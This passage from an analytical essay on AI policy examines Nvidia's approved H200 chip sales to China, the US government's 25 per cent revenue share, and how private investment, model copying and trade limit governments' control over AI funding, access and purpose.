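Commercial interests seem to have limited political control when Nvidia won approval to sell its H200 chip. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months, and the government allowed sales that it had treated as a danger to national security. Critics of the Diffusion Rule also succeeded with help from the chip industry.

The government's share of the revenue is harder to explain as a security measure. Paying Washington 25 per cent of a chip's price does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese army. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, complained about the earlier H20 deal that "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". A government that cared only about relative power would have asked whether China gained more from the chips than the United States gained from selling them. Huang's account suggests that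 Trump made a simpler calculation and saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

But a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a small sum for a government. Even if Nvidia regained the whole Chinese market, which Huang put at about $100 billion a year, a 25 per cent share would be about half of one per cent of federal revenue. A strategic argument for the sales is that Chinese companies that build on Nvidia's chips will have less reason to buy Chinese ones and more to lose from a future ban. Beijing evidently took this possibility seriously, since it held back imports that its own companies wanted.

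Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, and several large Chinese internet companies wanted to buy them. They could trade only when both governments agreed, and on terms the American president had negotiated himself. Commercial interests persuaded Washington to approve sales more often, but either government could still block them. This outcome is better evidence than anyone's stated motives, and on balance it shows governments using commerce for political ends. The payments may even strengthen the arrangement, because the American government now earns money from a ban it can lift for a price.

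### Effects on the four tests

In the United States, private investment mainly limits political control over AI's funding. It also lets companies decide the direction of development, at least while they can raise the money themselves. The slow spread of AI also affects that direction, because it gives governments less reason to take over a laboratory and more reason to train engineers.

Copying makes it harder for governments to control who can use an AI model, but only after the model has been published. Trade also affects access, mainly by making governments more willing to grant it.

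These forces have the least effect on the purpose of AI development. A government can seek power through a technology that private investors fund and foreigners can buy, as the United States did with the internet. Under Ding's theory, it has a reason to do so, because a country that spreads AI faster than its rivals would gain power over them even if its government owned no laboratories.
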